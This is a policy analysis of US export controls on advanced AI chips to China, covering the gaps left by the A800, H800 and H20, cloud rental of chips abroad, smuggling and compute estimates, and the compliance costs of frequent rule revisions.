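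The H20 is the clearest evidence that the procedure was not the obstacle to closing gaps quickly. Between Raimondo's speech and the letter of April 2025, BIS issued four interim final rules on advanced chips and left the H20 out of all of them. Officials either did not want to restrict the chip or could not agree to. One plausible reason is that the 2023 limits were meant to restrict training, which the H20 did poorly, and its value for answering users only became obvious later. But BIS had recognised the importance of memory bandwidth by December 2024, when it controlled high-bandwidth memory, and it took another four months to restrict the H20.

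Remote access took longest to address, and there is more evidence about why. BIS had told companies in 2009 and 2014 that cloud computing was outside the EAR, and some lawmakers thought that only Congress could change this. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that Representative Michael Lawler introduced a bill in 2025 to extend export controls to remote access, and that the House passed it. Without waiting for the bill to become law, BIS controlled the chips going into the data centres instead of the rental service, which it could have tried earlier.

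The change of president added to the delay. BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule 22 months after the first reports of remote access. The rule would have restricted how data centres abroad could get chips and whom they could serve. According to The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), officials had designed it to close the remote-access loophole. The new administration dropped the rule in May 2025 and took another 18 months to replace its restrictions on data centres abroad.

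Once officials decided to act, they moved fairly quickly. In August 2026, The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* reported that a small group in the administration had been working on the issue in recent weeks. The rule came out in mid-November, so drafting and clearing it probably took three or four of the 44 months.

BIS may not have been the agency holding up the decision, since it credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, said they had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). This suggests other parts of the government had to settle the policy, though it doesn't show who had objected to it or for how long.

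A scandal may also have hastened the rule's release. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. Drafting had begun months earlier, so the scandal can at most explain when the rule was released.

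Relations with China are another possible cause. The administration had a fragile trade truce to protect, and had already loosened the H20 restriction as part of it. But Tang notes that the remote-access rule came out on the day Trump left for a trip on which he expected to meet Xi Jinping. If the administration had been delaying the rule to protect the truce, it had stopped doing so by then.

### What Chinese companies obtained in the meantime

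The most detailed estimates come from *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. The article converts each type of chip into "H100-equivalents" by dividing its peak 8-bit speed by the H100's.

| Route | Estimated number of chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| A800, until October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800, until October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
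| H20, until April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | Not estimated | 1,026,000 |

Chinese companies bought about 155,000 H100-equivalents of computing power in the form of A800s and H800s in roughly a year. Before the controls, they had bought an estimated 198,000 A100s, equivalent to only 62,000 H100s, over more than two years. They were buying computing power much faster under the first limits than before them. But demand for AI chips was also growing quickly, so purchases may have been even larger without the limits.

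Sales of the A800 and H800 averaged about 13,000 H100-equivalents a month while their gap stayed open, and H20 sales averaged about the same during theirs. This gives a rough estimate of how much computing power was sold for each month of delay.

The price was higher for the H20 because the conversion ignores memory. The 1.5 million H20s match 224,000 H100s in arithmetic speed, but about 1.8 million in memory bandwidth, which matters most when a model answers users.

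*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, values the H20 imports at almost $18 billion, which works out at about $12,000 per chip. ChinAI's *Computing Power Shifts in the AI Inference Era* describes an order by Tencent for 100,000 to 200,000 of a chip that Chinese companies had once neglected. The chip was apparently the H20, in which case the order was equal to roughly 7 to 13 per cent of all the H20s that reached China.

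The figure for rented chips is much less certain. ChinaTalk added up the known clusters that Chinese companies use abroad, such as one that ByteDance uses in Johor, Malaysia, and multiplied the total to allow for unreported clusters. It assigned a range to each number and ran a simulation that drew from those ranges many times, which gave results from 600,000 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents. A post from May 2026, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a far wider range, from 670,000 to 9 million. Its upper bound starts from the 16 million H100-equivalents that large American cloud companies hold and subtracts what American AI developers rent. Chinese customers probably don't rent all the rest, so the lower end is more likely.

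Some of the rentals were small. Shenzhen University spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) through an intermediary on an Amazon cloud account with access to A100s and H100s, according to a Reuters investigation carried by Asia Financial. Others supported some of China's best models. The Irish Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance, whose Qwen and Doubao it ranked among the world's top-performing language models, were training models in South-East Asian data centres owned by non-Chinese companies.

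Rented chips seem useful for large-scale training, although ChinaTalk doubts this because of the delay in sending data between China and the data centre. The chips in a training run have to exchange data with each other constantly, but they can all be in the same building in Malaysia while the engineers work from Beijing. The training by Alibaba and ByteDance is further evidence that rented chips can be used this way.

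### What DeepSeek did with 2,048 H800s

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-documented model trained on chips within the export limits. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, training took 2.788 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one chip running for one hour). The first stage, in which the model learned from a huge body of text, took 2.664 million of those hours. Extending the length of text it could handle took 119,000, and the final training to make it useful to people took 5,000. On 2,048 chips, the total comes to about 57 days.

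DeepSeek trained its model on less than 2 per cent of the 116,000 H800s that probably reached China. In principle, all of them together could have supplied the same number of GPU hours in a single day. A company therefore needed only a small share of the chips that came through the gap to train a model that DeepSeek rated as comparable to leading closed ones.

DeepSeek published the model in December 2024, fourteen months after Nvidia had to stop selling the H800 in China. BIS could not take back the chips that Nvidia had delivered before then.

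DeepSeek calculated the much-quoted cost of $5.576 million by multiplying the GPU hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The figure leaves out staff, as well as earlier research and test runs, which can use a lot of computing power. It is also not what the cluster cost to buy. At an illustrative $20,000 per chip, 2,048 H800s would have cost about $41 million before any servers or networking.

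In the final stage, DeepSeek also trained V3 on examples produced by one of its DeepSeek-R1 models, which are trained to reason through problems step by step. The 5,000 hours apparently don't include training that R1 model.

One training run also can't show how much the controls held DeepSeek back. With ten times as many chips, the company might have trained a better model or tried more ideas before choosing one. But the run does show that a Chinese company could train a very strong model despite slower links between chips, which were the only change for AI training that the 2022 limits had forced Nvidia to make.

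### How much computing power China has

ChinaTalk estimates the total available to Chinese companies at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure is between 1.8 and 4.8 million.

| Source | Median estimate, H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
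| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

The first row includes the A800, H800, H20 and AMD's MI308, which together make up about 14 per cent of the total. Rented chips make up about 36 per cent. On these numbers, half of the computing power available to Chinese companies came through gaps that BIS knew about and took between one and four years to address. This result depends mainly on the estimate for rented chips, and at the bottom of that estimate's range the share would be closer to 40 per cent.

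In ChinaTalk's companion article, also called *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a second writer checked the total by adding up what Chinese companies would need to train their models and serve their users. The largest item for serving users depends on a guess that Chinese businesses use AI models through their own software about 40 per cent as much as American ones do. The two writers worked separately and reached nearly the same number, according to ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, which gives 2.5 to 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but both totals depend on so many guesses that some of it could be luck.

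Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives a much lower figure. It estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or roughly a million H100-equivalents. The figure is lower mostly because Epoch AI excludes smuggled and rented chips and counts only Huawei among Chinese chip makers. With the same exclusions, ChinaTalk's estimate would be about 1.2 million. The two estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk took many of its shipment figures from Epoch AI.

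Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods. One starts with the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations allege were diverted, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by how much each probably sells. An earlier estimate by the think tank CNAS (2025) was about 140,000 chips in 2024 alone. Trade data also point to smuggling on this scale. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving.

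Smuggling also limits what BIS gains by closing a gap. After the H20 letter, the Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips had entered China illegally between April and July 2025. Epoch AI converts this to about 44,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than three months of H20 sales had supplied. Smugglers would have brought in some of these chips anyway, so not all of them replaced H20s. The smuggled chips also supplied far less memory bandwidth than the H20 sales had.

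### Would notice have made things worse?

BIS defended its procedure in its replies to comments on the 2022 rule. Some commenters had called for earlier consultation, one wanted more time before such rules took effect, and another complained that BIS did not seem ready to explain its own rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security agreed that consultation reduces unintended consequences and that longer delays make compliance easier. But it argued that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers "substantial time" to acquire chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. It expected to make some mistakes, but preferred to impose the controls at once and correct those mistakes after reading the comments.

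Later events support part of this argument. In the month between the release of the October 2023 rule and its general effective date, Nvidia tried to deliver 2024 orders early, until the government brought the date forward. The H20 letter gave no notice and left Nvidia with stock it no longer needed. With even a month's warning, the company could have shipped some of that stock to China.

Secrecy also evidently kept investors from fully expecting the October 2023 rule. Nvidia's shares fell 4.7 per cent on the day BIS released it, their sharpest one-day fall in over two months, according to Hetzner (2023) in *Nvidia thought it found a way around U.S. export bans*.

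But buyers could order the chips legally for long periods. At 13,000 H100-equivalents a month, a six-month delay would have let in about 80,000, or more if buyers had rushed. Almost twice that many got in through the A800 and H800 gap. BIS was right that giving notice would have let in more chips, but even more got in because it was slow to publish its rules.

Officials also, in effect, gave companies notice unintentionally. After Raimondo's speech in December 2023, any Chinese company could guess that the H20 might be restricted next, and it had 16 months to prepare. Nvidia's H20 sales reached $4.6 billion in the quarter of the restriction, about a fourth of all H20 revenue up to then. Those sales could equally reflect stockpiling or ordinary demand, because DeepSeek's success had led many Chinese companies to run models for their own users. ChinAI gives that as the reason for the Tencent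 order.

BIS's argument applies less well to rented chips. An H20 already in Shanghai keeps working whatever BIS does next, so Chinese companies benefit from buying early. A Chinese company that rents a cluster in Malaysia could lose access to it in February 2027, even if it signed the lease early, because the new rule also covers existing services. The long delay in restricting remote access may therefore do less lasting damage than the delay in restricting the H20, although BIS can't undo the training Chinese companies have already completed.

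### Leaky controls or lessons in chip design?

People who think the controls worked despite the leaks can point to China's small share of the world's computing power. Epoch AI found that the share had fallen over time and was smaller than that of any of the biggest American cloud companies. Google had about a quarter of the world total. ChinaTalk estimates China's share at about 14 per cent, even counting smuggled and rented chips.

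Prices are better evidence because they don't depend on guesses about the total. Smuggled servers can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. Chinese buyers would not pay that if they could easily get enough chips legally or make do with domestic ones. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* says that software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

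Huang disagreed, arguing on a podcast in 2026 that China already had enough computing power to build leading models because developers can divide the work among a larger number of weaker chips. ChinaTalk replied that chips differ in ways that a single total does not show. The black-market prices are also evidence against Huang's argument, since they suggest buyers do not regard weaker chips as good substitutes.

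The opposing view is that companies mainly learned from each narrow limit how to design around it. Nvidia cut whatever BIS measured and kept or improved the rest. On this view, the limits also led Chinese developers to need fewer American chips. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, argues that shortages probably encouraged efficient designs such as DeepSeek's Multi-head Latent Attention, which compresses the data a model stores about a conversation. It also attributes increased demand for Chinese chips to the shortages. BIS had conceded in 2023 that its controls might create an opportunity for Chinese suppliers. By the end of 2025, Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of new AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed.

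The point about efficiency is weaker than it looks because DeepSeek published its methods, so American developers can use them too, on many more chips. Huawei's growth is a stronger point, although China was already trying to replace American chips before 2022 and would probably have supported Huawei anyway.

The A800 and H800 fit the second view well, because Nvidia left their arithmetic for AI training intact. The H20 fits it only in part, because the 2023 limits still restricted training while the gap was open. If Chinese companies had bought 1.5 million H100s instead of H20s, they would have had nearly seven times as much arithmetic for training. But the limits did not restrict how fast the same number of chips could read memory to answer users.

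Neither view explains the largest gap. A Chinese company that rents B200s in Malaysia is using chips far above every limit in 3A090, and BIS could not have stopped it by setting better per-chip limits.

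## What did frequent revision cost in predictability?

Frequent changes to the chip limits also harmed people who did not want to get around them. How much depended on how far ahead each of them had to plan.

Chip designers plan furthest ahead, because a new chip takes years to design and they order parts and factory time long before selling it. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers had reached $390 billion by November 2026, more than three times its revenue for the quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

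Data-centre builders need land, electricity and customers as well as chips, and a customer's lease can outlast several export rules. In 2024, a Malaysian operator with no Chinese parent could buy H100s without a licence. In January 2025 BIS announced a national cap that was due to apply from May, then dropped it two days before it took effect. Since 19 November 2026 the operator has needed a licence to buy more. If it already provides Chinese customers with a large amount of computing power, it must also get a licence by February 2027 to continue doing so.

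Foreign governments had a similar problem with the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS offered to double a country's allocation if its government gave assurances about protecting chips, but withdrew the whole scheme four months later. Most governments probably welcomed the change, since Morrison Foerster notes that American partners and allies had protested against the rule. The uncertainty didn't stop large projects. In May 2025 Nvidia listed a partnership to build data centres in Saudi Arabia and a new AI cluster in Abu Dhabi among its recent announcements, although BIS had not published a replacement for the rule.

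Compliance staff work to the shortest deadlines. They have to decide whether this week's shipment needs a licence, but they may need months to change the systems that screen orders. They have also left the most evidence, because many wrote to BIS.

### What exporters told BIS about the first rule

One commenter on the October 2022 rule thought that only the few people expert in both the EAR and semiconductors could fully understand it. The commenter expected other companies either not to know whether they were complying or to "over-comply" by refusing sales that the rule allowed. Another commenter estimated that the rule affected tens of millions of components, other goods, software and technology, and that each item needed marking, analysis or other handling.

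The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) denied that only a handful of experts could understand the rule, but rewrote 3A090 to simplify the calculations. In response to the complaint that it had seemed unready to advise the public on its own rule, BIS pointed to an hour-long public briefing, published answers to common questions, and training for the staff who dealt with the public. This was only a partial answer, because at the briefing BIS had left questions about undefined terms to the written comments, which it took a year to answer.

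Some of the confusion came from mistakes. One commenter said BIS had accidentally applied a national security control to technology for advanced computers, which created new licence requirements for every country except Canada. BIS agreed that it hadn't intended this and corrected it in October 2023.

Corrections could also create work for companies. In 2022 BIS restricted some encryption products that matched the performance of 3A090 chips, but left them under their old control list codes. Several commenters said their compliance systems couldn't handle this. BIS solved the problem a year later by adding the "z" paragraphs, but a company that had already built its own fix had to reclassify the products.

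Under the foreign direct product rules, a manufacturer abroad that used American tools might need to know whether its product would end up in a Chinese supercomputer or help make a part for one. BIS agreed that foreign manufacturers had a heavier burden. One commenter warned that they would replace American components and tools, even for less sensitive products, to stay outside the EAR.

Any complicated rule would have imposed most of these costs, even if BIS had never changed it. But companies incurred some of them again with each revision, because staff had to reread the rules, reclassify products and retrain colleagues.

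### GAO's review and the missing applications

GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, published in December 2024, examined the 2022 rule and the two rules of October 2023. GAO studied BIS's summaries of 145 public comments and interviewed four chip companies, two industry associations and one outside lawyer. It sorted the complaints into ten categories, including clarity, complexity, cost and too little time to prepare.

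One complaint was that two engineers could read the same part of a rule in completely different ways. Some companies had thousands of suppliers, each with its own interpretation. One company with a factory in China had suffered disruptions because its suppliers were unsure what they could send. Companies had hired staff and outside lawyers, and some had stopped exporting until they understood the rules. Others had dropped customers they thought might worry BIS, which is the kind of over-compliance the commenter had predicted.

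GAO didn't measure how common these problems were or what they cost, and companies with complaints are more likely to comment. It also didn't assess whether the rules achieved their aims. Some company representatives GAO interviewed thought BIS had become better at dealing with such problems, though they wanted it to go back to proposing rules first. BIS officials said they might continue to use interim final rules. In October 2024, a year after BIS released the second set of limits, it was still reviewing some of the comments on them.

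Licence applications might have shown how much trade the rules affected, but BIS predicted them badly. In 2022 it forecast 1,700 applications a year. The actual number was lower, but BIS never published it. Its forecast of 3,000 notifications a year under License Exception NAC was much less accurate. According to GAO, BIS had received only 66 since creating the procedure in October 2023, about 2 per cent of one year's forecast.

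A low count could mean that the rules affected less trade than BIS expected, that exporters gave up on sales they expected BIS to refuse, or that designers changed their chips to avoid the procedure, as happened with the H20. A commenter had asked BIS to include pending applications, intended denials and applications returned without a decision in any licensing data it released. Those figures would help to separate these explanations, but BIS replied that the law generally required it to keep such information confidential.

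### Complying with a rule that BIS had disowned

The complaints changed after May 2025, when BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule but left it in the regulations. Exporters now had trouble finding out which rules applied.

Felice Laird, a former Commerce Department official who advises mostly smaller companies, told a BIS advisory committee that June that she would still advise clients to comply with the published text. She summed up her view as "Either fix it or don't" (Export Compliance Daily, *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is 'Incredibly Unclear,' Industry Officials Say*, 2025). Her caution was reasonable because senior officials had promised tougher penalties and BIS had considered extending the period in which it could pursue certain violations. A client who followed her advice would still have borne the costs of a rule that BIS itself had called burdensome.

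Aaron Woolf of the Semiconductor Industry Association told the same meeting that some member companies were unsure whether even the October 2022 and 2023 rules still applied. Others had heard that they could use the AI Diffusion Rule's new licence exceptions, which made little sense to them if BIS was about to rescind the rule. BIS's guidance on Huawei chips also left companies selling uncontrolled goods unsure whether a routine sale might be a violation, because they often couldn't tell whether a customer used the listed chips.

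Woolf also suggested that BIS might underestimate the cost to designers because the industry members of its technical advisory committees tend to be compliance specialists, who may know little about their companies' long-term plans. He wanted the government to revive a separate committee that would give it regular contact with senior executives.

### What the H20 letter cost Nvidia

One sudden change cost Nvidia billions of dollars. Five days after the H20 letter of April 2025, the government told the company that the licence requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia first expected charges of about $5.5 billion, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. The final charge of $4.5 billion reduced its adjusted gross margin for the quarter from 71.3 to 61.0 per cent.

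Nvidia also reported $2.5 billion of H20 orders that it could not ship before the quarter ended, and expected to lose about $8 billion in H20 sales the next quarter. It would have lost most of that $8 billion under any effective ban, however much notice it had received. The $4.5 billion charge is a better measure of the cost of surprise, because Nvidia could have ordered fewer parts with enough warning.

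NVIDIA (2025) reported that selling about $650 million of H20 chips outside China let it release $180 million, a small part of the amount it had set aside.

Surprise also benefited BIS. VectorShift's summary of the May earnings call attributes the $2.5 billion in unshipped orders to the lack of a grace period. At roughly $12,000 a chip, those orders were for about 200,000 H20s that might otherwise have reached China.

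The Energy Mag reports that the highest revenue goal for the year in Nvidia's executive pay plan fell automatically from $190 billion to $160 billion after the new control. The reduction is close to the $26.5 billion loss that the company's own estimates imply, with $2.5 billion in the first quarter and $8 billion in each of the other three. But Nvidia's revenue that year was about $216 billion, well above even the original goal. Strong demand elsewhere let the company absorb a loss that would have ruined a smaller chip designer.

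Later permission to sell in China did not make the market predictable enough for Nvidia to plan around. In August 2026 the first H200s to reach China made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026). Nvidia assumed no revenue from data-centre processors in China for the following quarter, and did so again in November, even though it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in between. Nvidia can take such sales when they come, but it can't sensibly design a chip or reserve factory capacity for a market where it expects no revenue.

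### The affiliates rule

BIS imposed and suspended another interim final rule in the autumn of 2025. BIS's Entity List names foreign companies that need a licence to receive American goods, and a listed company could often avoid the requirement by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. From 29 September, BIS extended the restrictions to foreign companies that were at least 50 per cent owned by listed ones. Baker McKenzie explains that indirect ownership counted, so a factory was restricted if a listed company owned all of a holding company that owned 60 per cent of the factory.

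Exporters therefore had to trace the owners of their foreign customers, and the rule took effect at once. A month later, on 30 October, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced in a television interview that the government would suspend it for a year. The law firm ArentFox Schiff, which had already sent clients two alerts explaining the rule, described the experience as "whiplash" and noted that the news hadn't come from BIS. The suspension was part of a trade deal. In return, China suspended its licensing system for rare earth exports, according to Dibble, a lawyer at Bass, Berry & Sims.

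BIS formally suspended the rule on 10 November, after 42 days in force. It was due to return automatically a year later, so companies couldn't safely abandon the compliance work they had begun. *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) advised them to spend the year filling gaps in what they knew about their customers' owners. Kharon, which sells data for ownership checks, pointed out that BIS would still pursue companies that used front companies to evade controls during the suspension.

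The Bureau of Industry and Security filed the notice extending the suspension on 5 November 2026, five days before the rule was due to take effect again. The extension lasts only until 10 January 2027, so an exporter planning its work for 2027 still doesn't know whether it will have to check every customer's ownership against the 50 per cent test.

BIS handled this suspension better than the AI Diffusion Rule in that it changed the published regulations 11 days after Bessent's announcement, so exporters knew the suspension was legally valid. It issued the change as a final rule without prior comment, using the same exemption that lets it impose controls quickly. BIS could have suspended the AI Diffusion Rule the same way in May 2025, and Laird's clients would have known whether they still had to comply with it.

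### Tightening and reversal

Chip companies could expect tighter limits and prepare for them, even if they didn't know what the next ones would be. In a September 2022 speech, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States would seek as large a lead as possible in key technologies, rather than stay just a couple of generations ahead. BIS later cited the speech as an example of the government previewing its policy. In 2023 Raimondo promised updates at least once a year.

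| Date | Change | Direction | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | New limits based on TPP and density | Tighter | Chips designed around the 2022 limits |
| December 2024 | Control on high-bandwidth memory | Tighter | Growth of Chinese AI chips |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Tighter | Diversion through third countries |
| April 2025 | Letter on the H20 | Tighter | Supercomputer risk |
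| May 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule dropped | Looser | New administration |
| Summer 2025 | Licences for the H20 | Looser | Trade truce |
| November 2025 | Affiliates rule suspended | Looser | Trade deal |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | Looser | Decision by the president |
| November 2026 | Control on remote access | Tighter | Chinese companies renting chips abroad |

Companies still had a lot of work to do as the rules steadily tightened. Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, count four far-reaching updates in the last months of the Biden administration. But a company that prepared early for one of these rules could expect to use most of that work under the next.

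In April 2025, Cleary Trade Watch (2025) still described the second Trump administration as continuing to press forward. The next month, BIS announced that it was ending the AI Diffusion Rule. A company that had spent the spring collecting certificates for that rule had wasted much of its effort, while a competitor that had waited until the last week had saved money. If companies learn from this to delay, BIS will have a harder time getting them to comply promptly with its next rule.

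A new administration is entitled to drop a rule that it thinks is harmful, and keeping a bad rule for the sake of predictability would also do harm. Exporters had more reason to complain about how BIS made the change than about the change itself, because the way BIS did it left them unsure what the law was.

Rules tied to trade deals are harder to predict. When BIS changes a limit because chips have improved, an engineer can often anticipate the reason. But the affiliates rule depended on negotiations over rare earths, which a compliance officer has no way to forecast.

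Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend towards wider controls, though "in fits and starts". The rules on where chips may go and who may use them match that description better than the chip limits do. BIS now considers licences to export the H200 to China, which is far more powerful than the H20 it restricted in 2025.

### Did the reversals push China towards its own chips?

Chinese suppliers were benefiting before any reversal. One commenter on the October 2022 rule reported that it had significantly boosted China's own materials makers. GAO's interviews and comments, which also predate the reversals, include complaints that foreign companies were replacing American products in their supply chains. These effects must have come from the controls themselves or from the expectation of more controls.

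Chinese companies nevertheless continued to buy the American chips they were allowed to have. H20 sales were still large when the April 2025 letter arrived, two and a half years after the first limits. Sales then fell and had barely recovered by October, even though the United States had begun to grant licences that summer, which suggests that the ban was not the only cause of the fall.

By then the Chinese government had also become an obstacle. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, said in early 2026 that Washington had approved small amounts of H200s but that the company didn't know whether China would let them in (quoted in aggregoctt, *Nvidia has another record quarter amid record capex spends*). In May, Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had conceded the Chinese market to local companies (Wccftech, *NVIDIA Expects Zero Revenue From China*, 2026).

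Chinese buyers seem to have been more willing to import the chips than their government was, since ByteDance and Tencent took H200s once Beijing allowed them to. If the reversals mattered, they probably did so mainly by strengthening the case of Chinese officials who wanted to limit imports. Those officials could point out that Washington had cut off the H20 without notice and then offered it again during trade talks.

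It is hard to say how much difference the frequent revisions made, because China was already trying to replace American chips before 2022. A permanent ban on the H20 would also have sent its buyers to Huawei, perhaps faster. In May 2025, Huang warned that a $50 billion market was effectively closed to American companies and that Chinese AI would advance with or without their chips, Fierce Sensors reported. But he was arguing against the controls themselves, not how often they changed, and Nvidia clearly stood to gain from loosening them.

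The reversals may still have given the United States a poor combination of results. China had reason to invest as if the ban were permanent, while its companies could buy American chips whenever Washington allowed it.

### Can uncertainty be useful?

Some uncertainty might help BIS. A company that trusts a published limit can safely design a chip 1 per cent below it. If it thinks BIS might restrict such a chip anyway, it may leave a wider margin or not make the chip at all. Raimondo's warning in December 2023 relied on this idea.

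Suppose a chip just below the limit would earn $6 billion in a year, and a much slower one $4 billion. If BIS is likely to ban only the faster chip after six months, that chip would earn about $3 billion, and the slower one is the better choice. But if BIS is equally likely to ban both, the faster chip still earns more. Uncertainty discourages companies from designing up to a limit only when they can reduce their risk by choosing a slower chip. A general fear of new rules, elections or trade disputes doesn't have this effect.

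Nvidia's behaviour gives the idea little support. Just after BIS changed the limits to cover the A800 and H800, the company still built the H20 right under the new threshold, and it kept selling the chip after Raimondo's speech. Chinese buyers spent almost $18 billion on H20s, about four times the charge Nvidia eventually took. Even if the company had known a ban would come, it would have had good reason to go ahead.

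The low use of License Exception NAC also suggests that unpredictability did little harm. Nvidia could not be sure which notifications BIS would accept, but it responded only by making its chips slightly weaker, so that it could sell them without notifying BIS.

There is better evidence for the idea after April 2025. The vague criteria in the H20 letter left Nvidia no clear limit to design to. That August, according to Fortune, the company was asking the government to let it sell a modified version of its newer Blackwell chips in China, whereas it had designed the A800 and the H20 to need no licence. A ban with vague criteria may have deterred Nvidia where a warning had not. However, Huang had said that Nvidia couldn't modify the H20 any further to comply, so the company may have had no other product worth offering.

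Uncertainty also affects companies that never tried to design around a limit. The exporters in GAO's review who dropped customers or halted shipments did so because they were unsure what BIS would allow, and some of the trade they gave up was probably legal. They had less to gain from taking a risk than Nvidia did with the H20. BIS has never officially defended its revisions by saying that uncertainty is useful, and in 2023 it named clearer rules as one of its two key objectives.

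## Would limits written differently need fewer revisions?

Nvidia built the H20 1.3 per cent below the 2023 limit despite the risk of another rule. Any published limit gives companies a reason to build chips just below it. A chip's value to buyers rises gradually with its speed, but once it reaches the limit, its maker needs a licence. The most profitable chip to sell in China is therefore usually the fastest one that needs no licence. If BIS lowers the limit, companies design their next chips to fit the new one.

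Limits can still work under these conditions, since the H20 had only 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed. The bigger difficulty is that buyers pay for several properties, including arithmetic speed, fast links, and fast and plentiful memory. If a designer would lose the Chinese market by adding arithmetic speed, it can put the same silicon, power and money into memory instead. In GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a study of older limits on whole computers, industry representatives predicted that once the government chose a benchmark, designers could get around its purpose.

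### How often the older computer limits moved

In 1991 the Commerce Department began using millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) to decide which computers needed an export licence. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) counts seven presidential revisions between 1993 and January 2002, which raised the limit nearly a thousandfold. From August 2000 to January 2002, the limit for countries such as China and Russia rose from 20,000 to 190,000 MTOPS.

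All these increases loosened the control. The government made them because ordinary computers kept catching up with the limit. In August 2000 the administration expected an eight-processor machine of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months, so it set the new limit at 28,000.

Congress had made such changes harder in its 1997 defense act for fiscal 1998. According to the U.S. Code, the act set a level of 2,000 MTOPS but let the President choose another. The President first had to report to Congress on whether other countries sold computers of that speed, on all their potential military uses, and on how those uses would affect national security. A new licensing level could take effect at once, but the level at which exporters had to notify the government could change only 180 days after Congress received the report.

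GAO found the reports inadequate. The August 2000 report covered 22 of the 172 known military uses of computers up to the new limit. The December 2001 report listed ten companies that would sell machines of about 190,000 MTOPS in early 2002, but only one, Unisys, was doing so that May. Commerce had not itself studied foreign suppliers because the industry had "made its case informally". The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* also records complaints that the reports contained too little about national security. The reporting requirement therefore produced little good analysis, but it gave GAO written claims to check.

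By 2000 officials and companies agreed that MTOPS was out of date, partly because it ignored memory access times and the connections between processors. Commerce told GAO in 2002 that replacing the measure would require a change in the law. The 1998 act let the President choose a new number but specified MTOPS as the measure.

The government replaced MTOPS in 2006 with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), which counts trillions of calculations per second and gives more weight to the vector processors used in some supercomputers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) followed an agreement among the Wassenaar countries. The new limit was also looser. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that 28 of the 29 computers Commerce had licensed under extensive conditions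 since 2002 would no longer need a licence.

BIS raised the APP limit at least four times in the next ten years. One increase came under a 2009 Wassenaar agreement, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*. Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012), Visual Compliance's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, and Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) record further increases. This was steadier than seven revisions in nine years, but slower. Fourteen months passed between the 2009 agreement and the President's report to Congress in February 2011.

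That delay mainly inconvenienced exporters, who had to keep applying for licences they would soon no longer need. A fourteen-month delay in tightening a limit on AI chips would allow more chips to be exported. The older limits are therefore better evidence about stability than about how to close a gap quickly.

### Several limits joined by "or"

The October 2022 rule applied only to chips that reached both 4,800 in arithmetic and 600 gigabytes per second in links. If BIS had written "or" instead of "and", the A800 and H800 would have needed licences because of their arithmetic, and the H20 because of its links.

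Under an "or" test, which restricts any chip that reaches either limit, Nvidia would probably have designed a different chip. A chip just below both limits could have had twice the H20's arithmetic speed and two-thirds of its link speed. Its memory could have been as fast as Nvidia could make it, because an "or" test only controls the properties it lists.

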